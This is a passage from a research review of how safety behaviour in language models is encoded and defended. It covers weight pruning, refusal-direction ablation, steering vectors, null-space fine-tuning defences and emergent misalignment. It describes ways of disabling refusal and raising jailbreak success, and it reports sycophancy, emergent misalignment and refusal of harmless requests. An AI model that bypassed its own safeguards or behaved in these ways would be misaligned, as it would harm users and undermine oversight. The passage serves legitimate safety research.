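Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, edited individual weights instead. They collected harmful answers from copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two larger Qwen2.5 models in which they had disabled refusal. For each weight W they computed

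I = W × ∂L/∂W

where L is the loss on those answers (low when the model finds them likely). Setting W to zero changes the loss by about −I, so a strongly negative I marks a weight that helps to produce harmful answers. They also ranked the weights by their importance for ordinary instructions, struck the most important of these from the list, and set the rest of the harmful ones to zero.

The list contained 0.0005% to 0.001% of all parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in an 8-billion-parameter model. Deleting these weights sharply reduced harmful answers, even when the team bypassed refusal, and left most general abilities intact. The effect varied between models. After further fine-tuning on harmless instructions, harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.036 in the pruned Llama model and 0.300 in the original. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was 0.153 in the pruned version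 and 0.224 in the original.

Weights the team identified from one type of harm also affected others. For example, deleting the weights for malware reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The lists for different harms shared many weights with one another and almost none with a list for trivia questions.

The controls are better than in much of this literature. Deleting an equal number of random weights of the same size from each matrix did not reproduce the effect, and neither did deleting the next weights in the ranking. When the team targeted factual knowledge, harmful answers and factual accuracy declined in proportion, so the method does not selectively remove every ability it targets.

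Pruning impaired other abilities, instruction following most of all, and made the models refuse more harmless questions about money. Orgad and colleagues claim only that the weights are necessary for harmful answers, not that they are sufficient, because a model reduced to those weights alone collapses. Fine-tuning the pruned models on 30 harmful examples largely restored the behaviour, so pruning had not removed the underlying knowledge.

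The separation between harmful and ordinary abilities seems to result from alignment training. It was greater in aligned models than in their base versions. In OLMo 3 7B, it did not extend beyond refusal until the DPO stage of training.

The same team applied the method to emergent misalignment, with training data on bad medical advice, extreme sports and risky investments. They fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples from one domain, used its answers to another 1,000 prompts to find the responsible weights, deleted those weights from the original model, and then fine-tuned the edited model. It still learned to give bad advice within the domain, but misbehaved less outside it. In most cases, deleting the weights found with one domain also protected against training on another. Deleting random weights or the weights for harmful answers did not help. So emergent misalignment shares weights across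 its domains, but these are not the weights required to answer dangerous requests. Nadaf, by contrast, tried to prevent the effect by projecting a persona subspace out of the weight gradient, and failed.

### How both results can hold

Sparsity and low dimensionality are different properties. Ten weights per million in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix is about 168 weights. If they are each in a different row and column, they form a matrix of rank 168, which a few directions cannot span. Conversely, removing one output direction from an update usually changes nearly all of its entries. A search through the top singular vectors could easily miss a scattered set of weights, even if they were important.

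The two teams also used different selection methods. Ponkshe and colleagues ranked directions by how much training had changed the weights along them, and kept those that useful training also needs. Orgad and colleagues ranked weights by their effect on harmful answers, then discarded those that mattered for ordinary tasks. A search designed to exclude the shared part is much more likely to find a separable remainder, but it provides little information about how large the shared part is.

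Refusing a harmful request and being able to answer it are separate abilities, since deleting the weights for either one left the other largely intact. Alignment updates mainly teach a model when and how to answer, whereas the ability to describe a poison comes mostly from pretraining. The candidate subspaces came from the weight changes made during alignment, but the pruning removed whole weights, including what they encoded before alignment.

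Model size may also contribute to the disagreement. Orgad and colleagues found that separation is stronger in larger models, and their main experiments used models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, while the subspace study used models of 1 to 7 billion. Running both procedures on the same model would show how much of the disagreement remains.

### Subtracting opposite fine-tunes

Another way to discard what two kinds of training have in common is to subtract one update from the other. Fierro and Roger fine-tuned a model twice from the same starting point, once on answers that displayed a trait and once on answers that displayed its opposite. A system prompt requesting the trait or its opposite had produced the answers, and they removed this prompt before training. The behaviour vector is

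w = θ₊ − θ₋ = ΔW₊ − ΔW₋

where θ₊ and θ₋ are the weights of the two fine-tuned models. The starting weights cancel. Suppose that both updates contain a common part c, such as the length and format of the answers, and that the trait adds s to one and −s to the other. Then w = (c + s) − (c − s) = 2s. Real updates will not cancel this neatly, but the subtraction addresses a weakness of the alignment updates above, in which safety and general instruction following arrive together. Adding a multiple of w to the weights strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

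Fierro and Roger compared weight steering with activation steering along persona vectors, using the same narrow training data. Weight steering worked better on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) when the tests differed more from the training data, especially at changing the content of answers and not only their tone. The result was similar for steering towards "evil", where activation steering carried over less well to multiple-choice questions about ethics. It also led the model to contradict its own reasoning more often when it reasoned before answering.

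In a third test, they trained a model never to refuse maths questions, then tried to restore refusal of harmful requests phrased as maths problems. Weight steering restored it, but activation steering based on the same refusal examples failed. Mixing refusal examples into the training data also generalised surprisingly well, which made it a serious alternative to weight steering in this test.

The comparison used only one method of activation steering, and the checks for side effects were narrow multiple-choice tests. Success with w is evidence that the whole vector has a causal effect, but the vector has as many entries as the model has weights. With LoRA updates of rank r, it can contain up to 2r directions in each matrix, and adding them all at once does not show which ones matter. The vectors did carry some information across fine-tunes, since the cosine between an "evil" vector and a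 new update predicted, with a few exceptions, whether the update came from data that cause emergent misalignment.

### Defences that confine fine-tuning to a null space

If safety and usefulness were inseparable in every sense, no restriction on fine-tuning could preserve one without sacrificing the other. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, report a restriction that apparently does so. Their method, GuardSpace, runs an aligned model on a few hundred harmful prompts and records the inputs to each weight matrix as the columns of X. It then confines the LoRA update to the null space of these inputs, the directions in which they have no component. With P as the projection onto that space, the update is BAP, and since PX = 0,

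(W + BAP)X = WX

However B and A change, the layer's output for the sampled prompts stays the same. In a three-dimensional example, if every harmful prompt gives an input of the form (a, b, 0), training may change only how the matrix responds to the third coordinate. (GuardSpace also starts B and A from parts of W that matter little for harmful prompts, and adjusts W so that the model is unchanged at the outset.)

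The guarantee is exact only if the prompts leave some directions entirely unused. The projector uses 520 prompts by default. At ten tokens each, they would supply 5,200 activations, more than the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-2-7B's residual stream. Few directions will then have exactly zero energy, so the projector presumably has to treat very small values as zero.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on four tasks with 10% unsafe examples in the data. With ordinary LoRA, a classifier flagged 43.1% of the model's answers as harmful on average. GuardSpace reduced this to 2.7%, below the original model's 4.4%, and its average task accuracy was 64.4%, slightly higher than LoRA's 62.7%. On GSM8K with 20% unsafe examples, the harmful rates were 60.0% for LoRA and 2.4% for GuardSpace. Across four other models, the average rates were 53.5% for LoRA and 7.6% for GuardSpace.

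The projector did most of the work. Without it, the harmful rate on GSM8K rose from 3.6% to 52.0%, while accuracy barely moved, from 28.0% to 28.6%. The cost was larger on AGNEWS, a news classification task, where accuracy was 91.7% without the projector and 85.6% with it. (Accuracy figures for this task need some caution, because plain LoRA scores 84.3% in one table and 64.7% in another.)

The GuardSpace result contradicts Ponkshe and colleagues' forecast that projection would reduce usefulness about as much as harmfulness. It does not contradict their finding about safety subspaces, because GuardSpace does not depend on one. Their projection uses the largest directions of an earlier update to limit what an update writes, whereas GuardSpace uses activations on harmful prompts to limit what an update reads. GuardSpace can work even if harmful prompts share most of their strong directions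 with maths prompts, as long as the remaining weak directions are enough to learn the new task.

For the same reason, GuardSpace's success is poor evidence that its protected directions are specific to safety. The main ablation compares the projector only with no projector. A projector built from harmless prompts might preserve refusal equally well by keeping the whole model closer to its starting point. Comparing GuardSpace's projector with that one, and with a random projector of the same size, would show whether the choice of harmful prompts matters.

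*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) proposes projecting safety updates into the null space of activations from general tasks to keep safety training from affecting the model's other abilities.

Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, respond to the entanglement result more directly. They accept that safety is spread out over the ordinary weights and look for coordinates in which it is less spread out. Their method, WSR-Tune, rotates each matrix's inputs to line up with the main directions of activations on harmful prompts, then freezes the 10% of rotated weights to which the loss on safe refusals is most sensitive. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the average attack success rate was 20.8% after ordinary fine-tuning on maths. Freezing weights chosen by the same rule without the rotation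 reduced it to 9.2%, and adding the rotation reduced it to 6.9%. With the rotation, maths accuracy was about two points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. Most of the protection therefore came from selecting weights by their effect on behaviour, as in the pruning study, and only a little from the new coordinates.

Kim and colleagues also measured how selective the frozen part was. On prompts not used to choose it, the frozen weights covered 32.1% of the activation energy for safety examples and 28.7% for maths, a ratio of 1.12. Rotation raised these figures to 53.0% and 35.9%, a ratio of 1.48. The improvement is modest, and they acknowledge that the separation is incomplete.

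Kim and colleagues' tests of rival defences are a reason to treat published scores carefully. AsFT, which penalises updates that stray from the alignment direction, matched ordinary LoRA's average accuracy in the GuardSpace experiments. But when Kim and colleagues ran it on Llama-3.2-3B with competition mathematics, it scored 7.8%, compared with 24.8% for LoRA. SaLoRA, an earlier defence that also uses a null space of activations, left that model slightly easier to attack than LoRA did (9.4% against 8.2%). Kim and colleagues did not retest GuardSpace.

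*SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software library for comparing such repairs, notes that developers typically test a defence on their own fine-tuned model with their own judge. The choice of judge can greatly affect the results. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions and found that some then answered safety prompts with a single letter. The classifier Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Two of the four GuardSpace tasks also train a model to answer with short labels, so some of the harm attributed to ordinary LoRA there could be meaningless replies misjudged as unsafe. The GSM8K results are less exposed to this problem and are the strongest evidence so far that a developer who controls the fine-tuning can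 keep a model refusing harmful requests without giving up the new skill.

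## Activation experiments on refusal, sycophancy and personas

The evidence that a single direction can control refusal comes from experiments that change a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. These experiments test causes more directly than a survey of weights can. But refusal is essentially a choice between two outcomes, so interventions with nothing else in common can change it in the same way.

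### One direction in 13 models

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they subtracted the mean activation on harmless instructions from the mean on harmful ones. They did this at different points in the model and kept the vector that worked best on a separate set of prompts.

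They then tested whether refusal depends on the direction, by preventing the models from representing it, and whether the direction is enough to cause refusal, by adding it. With the direction removed, the models answered many harmful requests that they had previously declined. With it added, they refused requests that they would normally answer. Gemma 7B, for example, would not list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

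Neither test would be convincing alone, since removing a direction might stop refusals by damaging the model, and adding a large vector might produce them by disrupting its processing. Arditi and colleagues found that removing the direction had little effect on other abilities, which makes damage an unlikely explanation.

Still, the result is narrower than the paper's title. The team chose each direction for how well it removed and induced refusal, so the tests show that a model has at least one such direction but leave open whether it has others. The two sets of prompts differ in subject as well as in whether the model refuses, so the direction may represent harmfulness as well as refusal. Removing the direction also did not always prevent refusal. With the developer's default system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), a classifier counted only 4% to 23% of attempts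 to bypass refusal in three Llama-2 models as successful.

### Truthfulness and refusal before and after post-training

Comparing base models with their post-trained versions can show whether the refusal direction existed before refusal training. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, mainly in the Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B families. They extracted a refusal direction and a truthfulness direction from each version. The truthfulness direction is the mean activation on true statements minus the mean on false ones.

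The truthfulness direction was very similar in the base and post-trained models, and the direction from either model could steer the other. The refusal direction differed between the two models. The post-trained model's refusal direction worked in the base model, but the base model's had little effect in the post-trained model.

Instruction tuning also left factual knowledge mostly in the same locations. To find these locations, Du and colleagues ran a model on a false statement, such as one that puts a city in the wrong country, and replaced one activation at a time with the matching activation from a true statement. An activation carried relevant knowledge if replacing it flipped the model's verdict from false to true. The resulting maps of these locations in Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version had correlations of at least 0.98 on all seven datasets.

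So post-training seems to keep the base model's representation of truth but to build or reorganise one for refusal. The one-way transfer suggests that a base model can already turn the right activation into a refusal, but does not reliably produce that activation when given a harmful request. The base model's own harmful-minus-harmless direction may mostly reflect subject matter. As with weights, two fine-tuned models can have nearly the same direction because both inherited it from the same base model.

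### Eleven kinds of refusal

Chat models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*) gathered 11 sets of prompts from four public datasets. The sets include requests for hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice, as well as prompts that treat the model as human, require abilities it lacks or leave out necessary information. One set contains harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse. For each set, they extracted a difference-of-means direction between its prompts and harmless prompts in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B.

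The resulting directions differ substantially. In Gemma, most pairs have cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs are nearly orthogonal. Refusals based on safety and content policy form one cluster, and refusals due to missing abilities or information form another.

A cosine of 0.5 is weaker evidence of a shared component than it looks, because ten of the 11 sets draw their harmless prompts from one pool. Suppose that two refusal sets have mean activations a and b, the harmless pool has mean c, and the three vectors are orthogonal and equally long. The directions a − c and b − c then have a cosine of exactly 0.5, though they share only the subtracted c. Real activations won't fit these assumptions exactly. A useful control would be to subtract the pool's mean from the mean activation for each of several harmless topics and measure how similar the resulting directions are.

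Joad and colleagues then steered each model along each direction on 200 test prompts, half of which should be refused and half answered. They chose prompts so that the unsteered model responded correctly to exactly half of each group. Steering increased both correct and wrong refusals, and the trade-off was similar for every direction, but the wording of the responses differed. The direction from prompts that treat the model as human produced responses emphasizing that it is not a person, while the direction from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

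They liken this to a single control knob. The headline figures are a poor test of that idea, because at the reported strengths every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the prompts in both halves, which leaves little room for the directions to differ. Results at lower strengths are more informative, and they show that the directions unrelated to safety took effect somewhat more gradually. The direction for incomplete requests hardly worked on Qwen, leaving both refusal rates near 50%.

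Removing directions gave less uniform results than steering along them. In Gemma, removing a direction derived from one kind of refusal turned at most 14% of refusals into answers, while removing one derived from a mixture of all 11 kinds turned 81%. The mixture also did best in Llama (70%, against 14% to 39% for single kinds) and in Qwen (87%, against 1% to 74%). Simple geometry could explain the contrast with steering. If a common core direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the direction for each kind of refusal, steering along any of those directions still pushes the activation along the core at half strength, and a larger coefficient makes up the difference. Projecting out one of those directions removes only a quarter of the core component (0.5²), and projection has no coefficient to increase.

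The low figures for single directions are hard to reconcile with the 2024 result, in which one direction derived from harmful requests was enough. They are also hard to reconcile with the team's finding that removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, while other kinds of refusal continued at rates of 30% to 50%. Differences in the test prompts may explain some of the discrepancy.

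To see what the directions have in common, the team used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for Gemma and Llama. They scored each SAE feature by how often it was active on prompts the model correctly refused, minus how often it was active on prompts it correctly answered. A feature active on 80% of the first group and 5% of the second would score 0.75. They kept the ten highest-scoring features for each of the 11 kinds of refusal. Steering with the average of those ten reproduced the trade-off, while random sets of features had much weaker effects. Some of the features recurred across the kinds, and the team calls these a core. A larger number, such as features for legal disclaimers, appeared in only one or a few kinds.

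Joad and colleagues read these features only at the last token before the model's answer. A common core at that point might represent only the decision to decline, not the reasons for it. Several core features fit this interpretation, because automated labelling tied them to harm in one dataset and to missing abilities in another. They acknowledge the limitation and leave earlier tokens to future work.

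### Separating the decision from the rest

Sharma and colleagues tried to remove the decision before comparing categories of request. They used six models: Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-3-27B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.3-70B. Their main dataset has 100 requests in each of five categories: harmful, copyright, sexual, deceptive and against policy. A request's contrast vector is the difference between the model's activations when it is instructed to comply and when it is instructed to follow safety policy.

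The next step is to measure the model's inclination to refuse. A neutral prompt asks for a verdict, and the decision margin is

μ = log P(REFUSE) − log P(COMPLY)

A margin of 0 means that the two are equally likely, and each extra unit multiplies the odds of refusing by about 2.7. The team pools the contrast vectors from all the categories, finds their principal directions, and keeps the two along which the vectors correlate best with the margin. These two directions span the decision subspace, D. The team projects D out of every contrast vector before extracting each category's two-dimensional subspace and computing the overlaps.

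This step is used because instructions influence a model more on some requests than on others. That variation appears in every category, since every category ends in the same choice between two words. Two categories could therefore share a leading direction even if the model detected them in unrelated ways. In Llama-3-8B, projecting out D lowered the average overlap from 0.83 to 0.67, so the raw overlap exaggerated the similarity. It did not in the other two small models, where the average rose slightly, from 0.25 to 0.27 in Gemma-2-9B and from 0.30 to 0.33 in Mistral-7B.

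Sampling error is a bigger problem for the overlaps. When the team refitted each category's subspace on resampled prompts, versions of the same subspace overlapped at 0.69 in Llama-3-8B, 0.40 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.33 in Mistral-7B, which they describe as 700 to 1,500 times chance. At the same layer, the subspaces of different categories overlapped at 0.54, 0.31 and 0.31, respectively. In Mistral, two categories' subspaces therefore overlap almost as much as two estimates of the same category's subspace. The estimates are too noisy to show whether the categories differ.

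Finally, they project out one category's subspace, as it was before they removed D, and record how the margin changes for all five. The table gives the results for two models. A negative number means less refusal.

| Subspace removed | Gemma-2-9B: same category | Gemma-2-9B: the other four | Mistral-7B: same category | Mistral-7B: the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against policy | −8.2 | −6.7 to −8.7 | −16.2 | −14.7 to −15.8 |
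| Copyright | +3.8 | +2.9 to +3.4 | −1.5 | −1.5 to −1.6 |
| Deceptive | −7.9 | −7.0 to −7.9 | −0.6 | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Harmful | −0.5 | −0.2 to −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 to −0.4 |
| Sexual | +1.0 | +0.3 to +1.3 | −17.3 | −16.2 to −17.7 |

The size of the effect depends heavily on which subspace the team removed and hardly on which requests they tested. In Llama-3-8B, the effects vary more between targets but still spread well beyond the category in question.

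Sharma and colleagues take such results as a sign that behaviours interact through shared representations. A shared output decision could produce the same pattern with no other shared mechanism. Suppose that the margin depends on the activation h through a single read-out vector w, so that μ = wᵀh. Projecting out a subspace with basis B changes the margin by

−(wᵀB)(Bᵀh)

The first factor measures how strongly the decision depends on the removed directions, and the second measures how far the activation extends along them. The formula does not include the subspace of the category being tested. The second factor is likely to be similar for every request, because all the test prompts have the same format and end with the same question. If the removed subspace has one dimension and the factors are 2 and 4, the margin drops by 8 for deceptive requests, sexual requests and all others.

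This model explains why the effects are asymmetric. Each subspace has its own effect on the decision, so removing the against-policy subspace can lower Gemma's margin on harmful requests by 6.7, while removing the harmful subspace lowers the margin on against-policy requests by only 0.2. The model also explains why overlap poorly predicts the size of an effect. Over the last 12 layers, the correlation between overlap and effect was 0.43 in Llama-3-8B, 0.16 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.21 in Mistral-7B, so overlap accounted for at most 18% of the variation in these models. Among the larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B showed positive correlations of about 0.35 and 0.21, but Mistral-Small-24B followed a different pattern.

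Two other results in the paper favour this explanation. With prompts from existing jailbreak datasets, Gemma-2-9B's subspace for sexual content had an overlap of 0.10 or less with the subspace for each of seven other categories, yet removing it lowered the margin by 3.7 to 4.2 in all eight categories. Removing only the part of Gemma's deceptive subspace that is not shared with its harmful subspace lowered the margin by 4.4 for deceptive requests and 4.1 for harmful ones. If removing directions specific to one category affects another this much, an effect that spreads across categories is not evidence that they share directions.

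The team explains effect sizes by both overlap and the angle between a category's subspace and the decision subspace, expecting smaller angles to produce larger effects. But in Mistral-7B, the deceptive subspace is closest to the decision subspace, at 35°, and has one of the smallest effects, while the sexual subspace, at 56°, has the largest. For several of the larger models, the team reports that larger angles go with larger effects. The angle roughly corresponds to wᵀB in the formula above. It may predict effects so unreliably because it omits how far the activations extend along the removed directions.

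Random subspaces produced effects 147 to 319 times smaller, but this control has the same weakness as Nadaf's. A more informative control would apply the same projections to harmless requests, or to an unrelated question with two fixed answers. If those margins moved just as much, the subspaces would have little to do with kinds of refusal.

Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis for sycophancy, using statements about geography, history, maths, science and matters of opinion, and found a similar pattern. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the subspace for opinions lowered the tendency to agree by 7.1 to 8.3 units in every category. They compared categories within each behaviour but did not compare refusal with sycophancy, so their experiments leave open whether the two behaviours share a subspace.

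### Persona vectors and user profiles

Work on personas spans several behaviours. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits that can be extracted automatically using only a plain-language description of each trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents them as a way to monitor and control character without retraining. Subtracting a vector can suppress a trait that fine-tuning introduced by accident. A later project built ten vectors, one for each pole of the Big Five personality dimensions, and combined them to mix several traits at once. Persona directions also appear in explanations of emergent misalignment.

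In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) used a similar method to compute a vector for a compliant persona. They wrote eight instructions to show the trait and eight to show its opposite, and paired each with 15 questions. A judge model discarded answers that were incoherent or did not show the intended trait. The vector is the difference between the two groups' mean activations over the remaining answers.

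Adding it reduced the refusal rate on 313 forbidden prompts from 97% to 2% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 69% to 32% in Qwen2.5-7B. Of Llama's answers, 42% complied and 56% were incoherent or only partly harmful, so the model did not simply switch from refusing to helping.

The persona vector is nearly orthogonal to the refusal direction, with a cosine of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Zhong and Li infer that steering does not work by directly cancelling refusal. A small cosine does not quite establish this, because a vector of length 10 with a cosine of −0.18 still moves the activation 1.8 units against refusal, which could matter if the usual gap between harmful and harmless prompts is about that large. Zhong and Li did not test the persona vector with this component removed.

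They tested whether removing the persona direction later in the computation brings refusal back. Removing it at the layer where they had added it restored Llama's refusal rate to 97%, but that only undoes the intervention. Removing it two layers later is more informative and restored the rate to 86%, compared with 2% for a random direction. Removing it another two layers later restored the rate only to 50%. They interpret these results to mean that the model still computes that it should refuse, and that the persona controls whether it acts on this. The timing supports that interpretation, but the residual stream carries an added vector forward, so removing the direction at a later layer also partly undoes the steering.

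It is also questionable how much of this concerns personas. The trait is compliance, and one of the questions used to extract its vector asks for information with no warnings or caveats. A vector built from such material could be close to the opposite of a refusal vector. The same study extracted vectors for eight traits less obviously related to refusal, including arrogance and patience, but did not measure their effect on refusal.

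A model's representation of the user may also affect refusal. *User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* divides this representation into the user's knowledge, intent, emotion and belief, and finds that each occupies a coherent low-dimensional subspace, rather than all sharing one generic user direction. Projections onto directions in these subspaces predict whether the model will refuse a particular prompt. Intervening along these directions changes the user profile that the model infers, which is causal evidence about the profile, but the evidence linking them to refusal is predictive. A user subspace could predict refusal without helping to cause it, because a user's apparent intent correlates with the request.

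### The safety cost of steering

Steering a model towards a trait with no obvious connection to safety can weaken refusal. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) compares steering vectors with the refusal direction in six models. Vectors for sycophancy and self-awareness pointed against the refusal direction and made jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusal) more successful, while vectors that pointed along it made jailbreaks less successful. The cosine similarity between a steering vector and the refusal direction predicted how much jailbreak success changed.

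If that overlap were the cause, removing the refusal direction from a steering vector should make the vector safe. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, tested this with vectors for power-seeking, self-awareness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). They also tried learning the direction to remove. In this method, they project a unit vector r out of a steering vector v and rescale the result, v*, to the length of v. An optimiser chooses r so that the steered model refuses harmful prompts at least as readily as the unsteered one, while v* has nearly the same effect as v on the intended trait and does not make the model refuse more harmless prompts. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks, averaged over the three traits and seven attack settings.

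| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

Removing the standard refusal direction helped only a little in two of the three models, so a steering vector's cosine similarity with that direction can predict the damage even though the overlap isn't the main cause. Removing the learned direction eliminated nearly all the damage, and the vectors kept most of their intended effect. Removing one direction was usually enough. With the power-seeking vector in Qwen2.5-7B, removing two directions reduced attacks slightly further but also removed more than half of the intended effect.

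This correction may be better described as adding refusal than as "removing a harmful component". Subtracting a multiple of r from v is the same operation as adding something that promotes refusal, and the optimiser's objective rewards refusal beyond the original level. In both Qwen models, attacks were less successful with the corrected vectors than with no steering. In Qwen2.5-7B this happened for most attacks whether the team added the corrected vector or subtracted it, although reversing the vector should have reversed the change if the effects were linear.

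Li and Kasneci tested whether different steering vectors damage refusal through the same direction. They learned r separately for each trait and found cosines of 0.24 to 0.84 between the resulting directions, with power-seeking usually the least similar. They then averaged the three directions for Qwen2.5-7B and removed the average from a sycophancy vector that had not been used to learn them. This vector raised the attack success rate by 10.6 percentage points before the removal and by 4.7 points after it. Removing a direction learned for that vector alone brought the rate 5.5 points below the level without steering.

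This is one of the better tests of a shared direction in the steering literature because it uses a held-out vector and measures behaviour. The result suggests that somewhat more than half of the damage is common to different traits. But the test covers one model and one held-out vector, and that vector hardly worked, raising sycophancy by only 0.05 on a ten-point scale. The test also lacked a comparison with a random direction or with the average of unrelated vectors.

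Steering toward a trait with no moral content also seems to make a model easier to attack. A vector that makes Qwen2.5-7B give shorter answers raised the average success of attacks by 8.0 points, nearly as much as the sycophancy vector did. But the effect varied widely, with one type of attack becoming 26 points more successful and another 21 points less. Removing a single learned direction again brought the average below the unsteered level, without making the answers longer. Experiments in which a persona vector weakens refusal should therefore include a vector for plain style as a control, because changing the length of answers can also weaken refusal.

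## Comparing models fine-tuned on different harmful data

A steering vector comes from a contrast that the experimenter chose, so it may have little to do with the changes that training would make. To compare those changes more directly, researchers studying emergent misalignment fine-tune several copies of one model, each on a different narrow set of harmful examples, and check whether the copies' internals change in the same way. If bad medical advice and insecure code produce the same internal change, that change is a good candidate for the cause of the broad misbehaviour.

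However, the copies also start from the same weights, usually with the same LoRA settings, and their training data often look alike. Most of the open work uses four datasets: the insecure code from Betley and colleagues, and three collections of bad advice on medicine, finance and extreme sports that Turner and colleagues released in 2025. The advice collections all contain user questions with prose answers, while the code dataset contains requests for code answered with code. Agreement among the three advice models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement that includes the code model.

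### One rate, many kinds of misbehaviour

The standard test, also from Betley and colleagues, consists of eight open questions unrelated to the training data. A judge model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish from a damaged model.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested how much this rate leaves out. They fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets and scored the 104 resulting models on eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, excluding test items from the training domain. They divided each change by the largest possible worsening, so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible score. The average change ranged from 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B to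 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B. The adapters did not reach part of Qwen's unusual architecture, which may explain why it barely changed. For twelve datasets, they also trained on the same prompts with good answers, which barely changed the scores, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause.

The standard rate tracked the average change well but left 40.5% of the variation in behaviour profiles unexplained. When two fine-tuned models had identical rates, their largest difference on any one behaviour was typically 0.28, four times what resampling the test items would produce. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code gave a score of zero on the standard questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18. So a single common factor, roughly the severity of the misalignment, accounts for somewhat more than half of the variation. The rest depends on the model, the data and perhaps chance, since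 the team trained each combination of model and data only once.

### A persona subspace in the untouched model

Nadaf looked for the common factor before any harmful fine-tuning. The experiments use one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. For each of four domains, Nadaf extracted a persona subspace by contrasting the model's activations under reckless and cautious descriptions of the speaker. The answers were the same under both descriptions, so the difference in activations reflects how the model represents the speaker rather than the content of the answer.

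The resulting subspaces overlap to a similar degree across all six pairs of domains, with an average of 0.513 and a range of 0.479 to 0.545. The core that all four domains share captures 89% of the code subspace and 94% of the extreme sports subspace, so code is not an outlier.

Nadaf then projected the subspace out of the activations on every forward pass while fine-tuning a copy of the model to be misaligned. This reduced the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions from 27.7% to zero. Projecting out a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left the rate at 27.5%. The persona subspace overlaps with a direction that represents the model's usual assistant character, so the projection might have worked by disturbing that character. Nadaf removed the overlapping component from the subspace and repeated the experiment, and the rate was still zero.

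The reverse experiment added the subspace to the activations of the original model. As the dose increased, misaligned answers rose from 0% to 45.4%, and at least 98% of answers remained coherent. A random vector of the same length had no effect. At the highest of these doses, the original model was more misaligned than the fine-tuned copy on seven of the eight standard questions. This experiment is less informative than the projection because the subspace came from prompts about a dangerously reckless speaker, so adding it should make a model talk like one. It shows that the subspace can produce misalignment, but not whether fine-tuning depends on it, which the projection tests.

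The projection also prevented the copy from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data. Its score for giving bad advice in its own domain fell from 0.902 to 0, and a model that never learns to give bad advice has nothing to generalise from. Nadaf accepts that the projection may have removed the capacity to represent a bad character at all, which would be a much less targeted intervention than preventing the narrow behaviour from generalising. The score cannot be used to determine which happened, because it comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result.

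The effect also depended on when the subspace was projected out. When Nadaf did this only after fine-tuning, while the model was answering, misalignment fell by about 36%, with a wide margin of error (17% to 52%). Either the fine-tuned model can produce the same behaviour in other ways, or the projection is less effective at that stage.

### Why changing the weights did so little

Projecting the same subspace out of the weight gradient left the rate at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the projection, and the model learned its narrow task nearly as well. One likely reason is that the projection restricts the update but leaves the original weights in place. Suppose a matrix W already writes partly along the persona subspace. If training changes the input from a to a′, the output changes by W(a′ − a), which can lie in the subspace even though ΔW has no component there.

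Nadaf also made three edits to weights after fine-tuning. One was meant to remove the standing tendency to misbehave while keeping the ability to portray a bad character, but it damaged that ability more than it reduced the tendency. Another subtracted the persona component, which made up only 0.3% of the weight update, and this did not selectively reduce misalignment in any of the three models tested.

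The third edit projected the subspace out of the matrices that write to the residual stream. Nadaf then added the persona direction from outside, in increasing doses, and the edited model became misaligned at the same dose as the unedited one. This is not very surprising, because the layers that read the direction were unchanged. The structure also re-formed, which is more striking. When Nadaf repeated the extraction on the edited model, about 97% of the new subspace lay inside the space that the edit was supposed to have cleared.

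All three edits changed weights along the same directions, which overlap with the misalignment direction about as much as chance would predict. Nadaf gives this as the reason they failed, so the failures don't rule out weight edits in general. Orgad and colleagues did reduce the spread of misalignment by pruning weights chosen for their effect on behaviour.

### The weak evidence from code

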